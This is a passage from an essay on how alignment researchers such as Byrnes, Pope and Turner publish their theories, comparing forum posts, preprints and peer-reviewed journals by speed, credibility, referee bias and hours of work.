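But the three-to-one ratio depended on how Kirchner and colleagues chose the papers. They had extended a 2020 collection by hand and suspected that it missed newer work, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and used it to search arXiv's artificial intelligence section. This added 4,621 papers, giving arXiv about two and a half times as many items as the forum. The classifier was only moderately accurate, so some of the added papers probably weren't about alignment, but the formal literature was clearly much larger than the first count.

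The field has grown a great deal since then, as the conference figures show, but formal work on human values is a much smaller part of it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a systematic review, started with 128 papers and added 44 from their bibliographies. It found that this literature began growing quickly around 2015 and consists largely of methods and proposals for how to think about the problem. A journal version of shard theory would have joined a fairly small literature, where it might have been easier to find than among thousands of forum posts.

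### Would a journal have helped?

A preprint was enough for activation addition to spread, because other researchers could judge the method by trying it. Peer review may have made the claims more accurate.

Byrnes's preprint didn't give other researchers a tool to try. Publishing in a journal might have brought his theory to the attention of more neuroscientists, who can't easily test it themselves and may rely more on referees' judgement. It would probably have helped less with machine-learning researchers, since most of them work on systems the theory doesn't cover.

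Shard theory might have gained more from a formal paper than Byrnes's theory would have, because Turner already had a suitable experiment. The maze paper could have stated shard theory in a few paragraphs, derived its predictions and compared them with those of a rival theory. Referees might have objected that the evidence was weak, but people who used the results would have known which theory the results were supposed to support. A preprint could also have done this.

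A lottery could measure the effect of publication. A funder could find 40 theoretical forum posts whose writers want help turning them into papers, choose 20 at random, and pay for the work. After three years, researchers could compare how often people outside the alignment community cited or tested the ideas in each group. Rice and Manheim spent about 150 hours on one conversion. At that rate, 20 papers would take about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. The lottery would measure the combined effect of rewriting and formal publication. To isolate the effect of peer review, the funder would have to get all 40 posts rewritten as preprints and submit only half of them to journals.

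## What speed and openness gained and what credibility was lost

Nobody has randomly assigned alignment theories to forum publication or peer review, but studies of publishing in other fields allow a rough estimate of what these authors gained and lost by choosing forums.

### How much time the forums saved

Byrnes published the second post of his series on 2 February 2022 and the fifteenth on 17 May, averaging about one post every eight days. People could read each post as soon as he finished it.

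Biomedical papers typically appear 8 to 10 months after submission, according to *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers* (2024). That figure covers many fields besides neuroscience, and neuroscience journals vary. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* (2020) estimates that publication may take only about four months if the first journal accepts the paper. But authors commonly try at least two journals, partly because others judge them by where they publish, and publication can then take years.

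Machine-learning conferences decide in around four months but reject about three-quarters of submissions. A paper with a one-in-four chance each time, resubmitted immediately after each rejection, would have a 44% chance of acceptance within two attempts and 58% within three, so a typical paper would need about a year. Revision might improve these odds, and a weak paper might never be accepted.

If Byrnes had sent a paper to a journal in early February 2022, it would probably have appeared between October and December. By the end of October, Pope and Turner had published their main essay, Miller had criticised it, and Middlebrooks had interviewed Byrnes about the series.

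Authors don't usually have to keep a paper private while referees read it. Most neuroscience journals and the big machine-learning conferences consider papers that are already online as preprints, though authors would be wise to ask the editor about a blog post. Someone who posts first and submits later can get most of the forum's speed, and peer review then mainly adds work for the author.

It is also unclear how much those months helped. In his first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes argues that it would be better to know how to prevent AGI accidents 10 years before anyone builds AGI, and better still 20 years before. Those ten months are about 8% of a 10-year lead and 4% of a 20-year lead.

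Byrnes also argues for starting early because scientists can take decades to accept a correct idea, as they did with evolution and plate tectonics. People have to refine the arguments, gather evidence and write good textbooks. He thinks the builders of AGI will need to believe the safety arguments, and so will politicians if the rules are to be compulsory. This is a reason both to publish early and to care about credibility. If winning people over takes 20 years, it could be worth spending a few months on a version that sceptical neuroscientists will read.

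### Open comments and changing text

Forum posts are free to read and to publish. Many journal articles are also free to read, though authors or their employers often pay to make them so. Readers can also reuse posts easily. One reader offered to translate Byrnes's series into Russian and soon had drafts of 12 posts.

In the comments under the first post, a reader with a background in computational neuroscience asked whether predictive coding networks, which learn by predicting their own inputs, would count as brain-like. Byrnes replied that for safety, such details mattered less than how a system calculates its training signals. The exchange clarified his subject but didn't test any of his claims about the brain.

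*The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* notes that earlier studies found relatively low levels of feedback on preprints. *More than feedback* (Fernández Gayol, 2026) explains that posting a preprint doesn't guarantee reviews, because no editor asks particular researchers to write them.

James Fraser has taught a short graduate course at the University of California, San Francisco, since 2020 in which students present a preprint, write a review and post it publicly. Marcus Oliveira teaches a similar course in Rio de Janeiro. A neuroscience class could review one of Byrnes's posts in the same way, and students would only need a LessWrong account to publish their review. They would know less than a senior specialist, but probably more about brain anatomy than most forum readers.

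Authors can also correct posts without an editor's permission. When Gleave questioned the electricity figure in Byrnes's first post, Byrnes corrected it in the post itself. He admitted that he had remembered 12 watts for the brain without checking it, and he traced the number through several papers to one from 1957 that gave 20 watts. Readers can see the correction and how the mistake happened.

The drawback is that a reference can stop supporting the claim it was cited for. Someone who cited the first post in 2022 for its electricity figure now sends readers to a page with a different figure. In the same post, Byrnes's answer to one objection originally linked to a post that he mostly disagreed with by July 2024, and he replaced that link with one to a later post of his own. His changelog explains both changes, but changelogs usually summarise edits without preserving the old text. A reader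 who wants the anatomy he deleted from the fifth post would need an archived copy.

Unlike a forum post, a journal article has an official version that stays the same, so citations to it remain accurate, but its mistakes also remain. The journal can publish a correction, but people who saved the original may never see it. If Byrnes had published his 2022 account of the anatomy in a journal and no referee had objected, it would still be in the literature.

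Preprint servers solve most of this by keeping each version separately. A forum author could do almost as well by saving a PDF before each major revision and linking to it from the changelog.

### How researchers judge unreviewed work

In *Credibility of preprints*, Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020) asked 3,759 researchers to rate how important 19 kinds of information were for judging a preprint's credibility. Most respondents rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of these concerned openness, such as links to the data, or independent checks, such as whether another group could reproduce the results, and the eighth was information about conflicts of interest.

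Most respondents gave low ratings to only two items, anonymous comments and simple endorsements by other researchers. LessWrong provides something close to both. Many of its commenters use pseudonyms, and karma is a simple endorsement from people who may not be researchers. A neuroscientist would learn almost nothing from the 60 points on Byrnes's second post, about learning from scratch.

Byrnes can't offer most of what the respondents wanted, because his theory has no new data or code to check. The closest substitute would be a signed assessment by an independent neuroscientist. Turner can offer more, since other researchers can rerun his maze experiments.

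Soderberg and colleagues surveyed an unrepresentative sample. About 70% of respondents favoured preprints, and those who liked or used preprints less tended to care more about whether the author had submitted the paper to a journal. The survey therefore probably understates how much peer review matters to sceptics. Respondents also described what they thought should matter, but busy people may use quicker methods to judge preprints.

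*A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* questioned 485 biologists who had served on grant, hiring or promotion committees. They cared a great deal about credibility but were dissatisfied with their ability to judge it, and often relied on a journal's reputation instead. More recently, Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, based on a late-2025 survey of 4,003 academics in the United States, concluded that academic careers there still depend mainly on peer-reviewed articles.

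Distrust of unreviewed work may be partly misplaced. The neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and his coworkers used a language model to compare 72,644 biomedical preprints with their later journal versions, according to a Chinese science newspaper (许, 2026, *撤稿率低一半，预印本是否更可靠？*). The main conclusions in the abstracts stayed the same in 39.9% of cases, changed slightly in 50% and changed substantially in just over 10%. The share that changed substantially fell from 17% for papers posted in 2019 to 5.7% for those posted in 2024.

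One critic suggested that overworked referees might now be reading less carefully. Rust thinks some authors had already taken referees' advice before posting their preprints. His study also covered only preprints that reached a journal, and according to *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers*, about a third of bioRxiv preprints had not reached one within two years.

These results are reassuring about ordinary biology preprints, whose authors mostly expect peer review and so have a reason to be careful. They are much weaker evidence about a long theory that its author never planned to submit for review. An outsider who trusts preprints in general could therefore reasonably be cautious about Byrnes's theory.

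### How an outsider would fare with referees

A journal might give the theories more credibility, but only if it accepted them, and referees may treat an unfamiliar author more harshly. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. Both also co-wrote the study.

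A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some referees saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, others saw only Inoua's, and a third group saw no name. The table covers 313 referees who had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

| Name on the manuscript | Referees recommending rejection | Referees recommending acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
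| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

If an editor required that neither of two independent referees recommend rejection, the paper would pass 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's.

Inoua's disadvantage was smaller when the invitation named him. People who agreed to review the paper knowing it was his were more lenient, and his results no longer differed statistically significantly from those of the anonymous version. Smith's advantage remained. The study also used only one paper, with an unusually large gap in prominence between its authors.

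Other studies differ on how common such bias is. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with 4,147 scientists in six fields, found little sign that an author's country or university affected how the scientists rated an abstract. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where referees who could see authors' names were more likely to favour famous authors and leading universities and companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference published fewer of its papers when referees could see who the authors were.

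None of these studies tested a scientist who had changed fields. Byrnes's physics papers make him less obscure than Inoua was, but a neuroscientist refereeing his work would find no brain experiments and no affiliation with a neuroscience department. Pope and Turner would have had even less to show. The evidence suggests that all three would be at a modest disadvantage at journals that show referees the authors' names.

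The unusual mixture of subjects might not hurt neuroscience-based alignment theories in peer review. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together, and found that more novel papers were more likely to be accepted. A paper that cited both hypothalamus studies and reinforcement-learning research would probably score highly on this measure. However, the people submitting to those journals presumably knew how to write for them.

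Machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from referees, which should help newcomers. Publishing on a forum first weakens this protection, because a referee who searches for a distinctive phrase such as "Steering Subsystem" will quickly find Byrnes. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet until they had finished collecting data.

A neuroscientist co-author would help more than anonymity. Referees would see a familiar name, and the co-author could correct anatomical errors before anyone else read the paper.

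### One theory, three routes

Suppose an author has finished a 15-part theory that touches on neuroscience throughout. The author could post it only on a forum, post it there and also put a single PDF on a preprint server, or keep it private and turn it into five journal papers.

Rice and Manheim's single conversion took roughly 110 to 150 hours. The example assumes 150 hours per paper, since each would combine several posts, plus 60 hours to answer referees. An "expert reader" is a neuroscientist who reads at least one part closely enough to notice a serious mistake. Waiting times start when the author finishes the text.

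| | Forum only | Forum and preprint | Journals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | None | 40 hours (assumed) | 1,050 hours (750 based on one measured conversion, 300 assumed) |
| Wait for the first part | None | None | 9–11 months (8–10 measured in biomedicine, 1 assumed for conversion) |
| Wait for the last part | None | None for the post, 1 month for the PDF (assumed) | 13–15 months (8–10 measured, 5 assumed) |
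| Expert readers | 3 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| What readers can cite | A web page that may change | A fixed version without peer review | A fixed, peer-reviewed article |

The timeline for the journal route assumes that the author converts one paper a month and submits it immediately, and that every paper gets two referees and is eventually accepted. It could easily take longer. When Huber and colleagues invited people to review a paper under the name of Inoua, an unknown author, only 22% agreed. At that rate, editors would need to send about 45 invitations to find ten referees.

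An alignment researcher could cite any of the three versions. A neuroscientist could usually cite the preprint or the article, but might hesitate to cite a forum post. A review limited to peer-reviewed work, such as *AI Safety for Everyone*, could cite only the article.

With these numbers, journals bring seven more expert readers than the forum alone, and each additional reader takes 150 hours of work. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the forum brings only three. If Byrnes's emails had already brought him ten expert readers, journals would add none. If conversion took only 50 hours per paper, the total would fall to 550 hours, or about 79 for each additional reader.

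Paying experts directly would be much cheaper. At $1,000 per review, which is within the range the Alignment Journal plans to offer, ten reviews would cost $10,000. Finding the reviewers might take 50 hours. If they signed their reports and the author published them under the posts, readers would also get the kind of independent check that Soderberg's respondents valued. An author who mainly wants to find mistakes should therefore probably pay for reviews before rewriting anything for a journal. Paid reviews wouldn't satisfy a hiring committee, though, and some neuroscientists might distrust reviewers the author chose.

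### Who should use which route

For an early-career author who wants an academic job, publishing only on forums is risky. One peer-reviewed paper would take about 210 hours and give a hiring committee a credential it recognises, though five would take more than half a working year. It would help to start early, because a paper submitted eight months before an application deadline might not appear in time. *When peer review drags on* suggests that preprints could support applications for grants and promotion in the meantime. *To preprint or not to preprint* describes them as citable proof that a researcher has been productive.

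This author also has the most to gain from a venue that hides authors' names from reviewers. It would make sense to submit one claim that can stand alone to such a venue, and to wait for the decision before publishing a forum post about it. This is slower, but most young researchers need a recognised paper more than they need comments a few months sooner.

A funded independent researcher such as Byrnes doesn't need publications to keep working. Spending 1,050 hours on five papers would displace a lot of research, so the forum and a preprint are a sensible default. He still needs neuroscientists to check his premises and take them seriously. One journal paper on learning from scratch, written with a neuroscientist, would probably do more to achieve that than converting the rest of the series. Both theories depend on that premise, and the paper would take roughly a fifth of the time needed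 for all five.

University neuroscientists have different incentives because their employers reward papers rather than forum posts. They already write in the style journals expect, so they would avoid most of the work of converting posts into papers, and their names and departments are more likely to help them with referees. Once they finish a paper, they could write a post about it in only a few hours.

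Preprints are becoming more normal for this group. Soderberg and colleagues note that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began letting researchers cite preprints in grant applications only in 2017. On 3 December 2026, NIH announced that it would soon propose a policy under which all the researchers it supports would share their results on eligible preprint servers. Its director said that many manuscripts appear late or never, which leaves the public waiting for work it has paid for.

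The proposal still has to go through public comment, and it wouldn't apply to Byrnes, Pope or Turner unless NIH funded them. But if it takes effect, neuroscientists will see far more work before referees have approved it. They may become more willing to read and cite an unreviewed theory, though that theory will compete with many more preprints for their attention.
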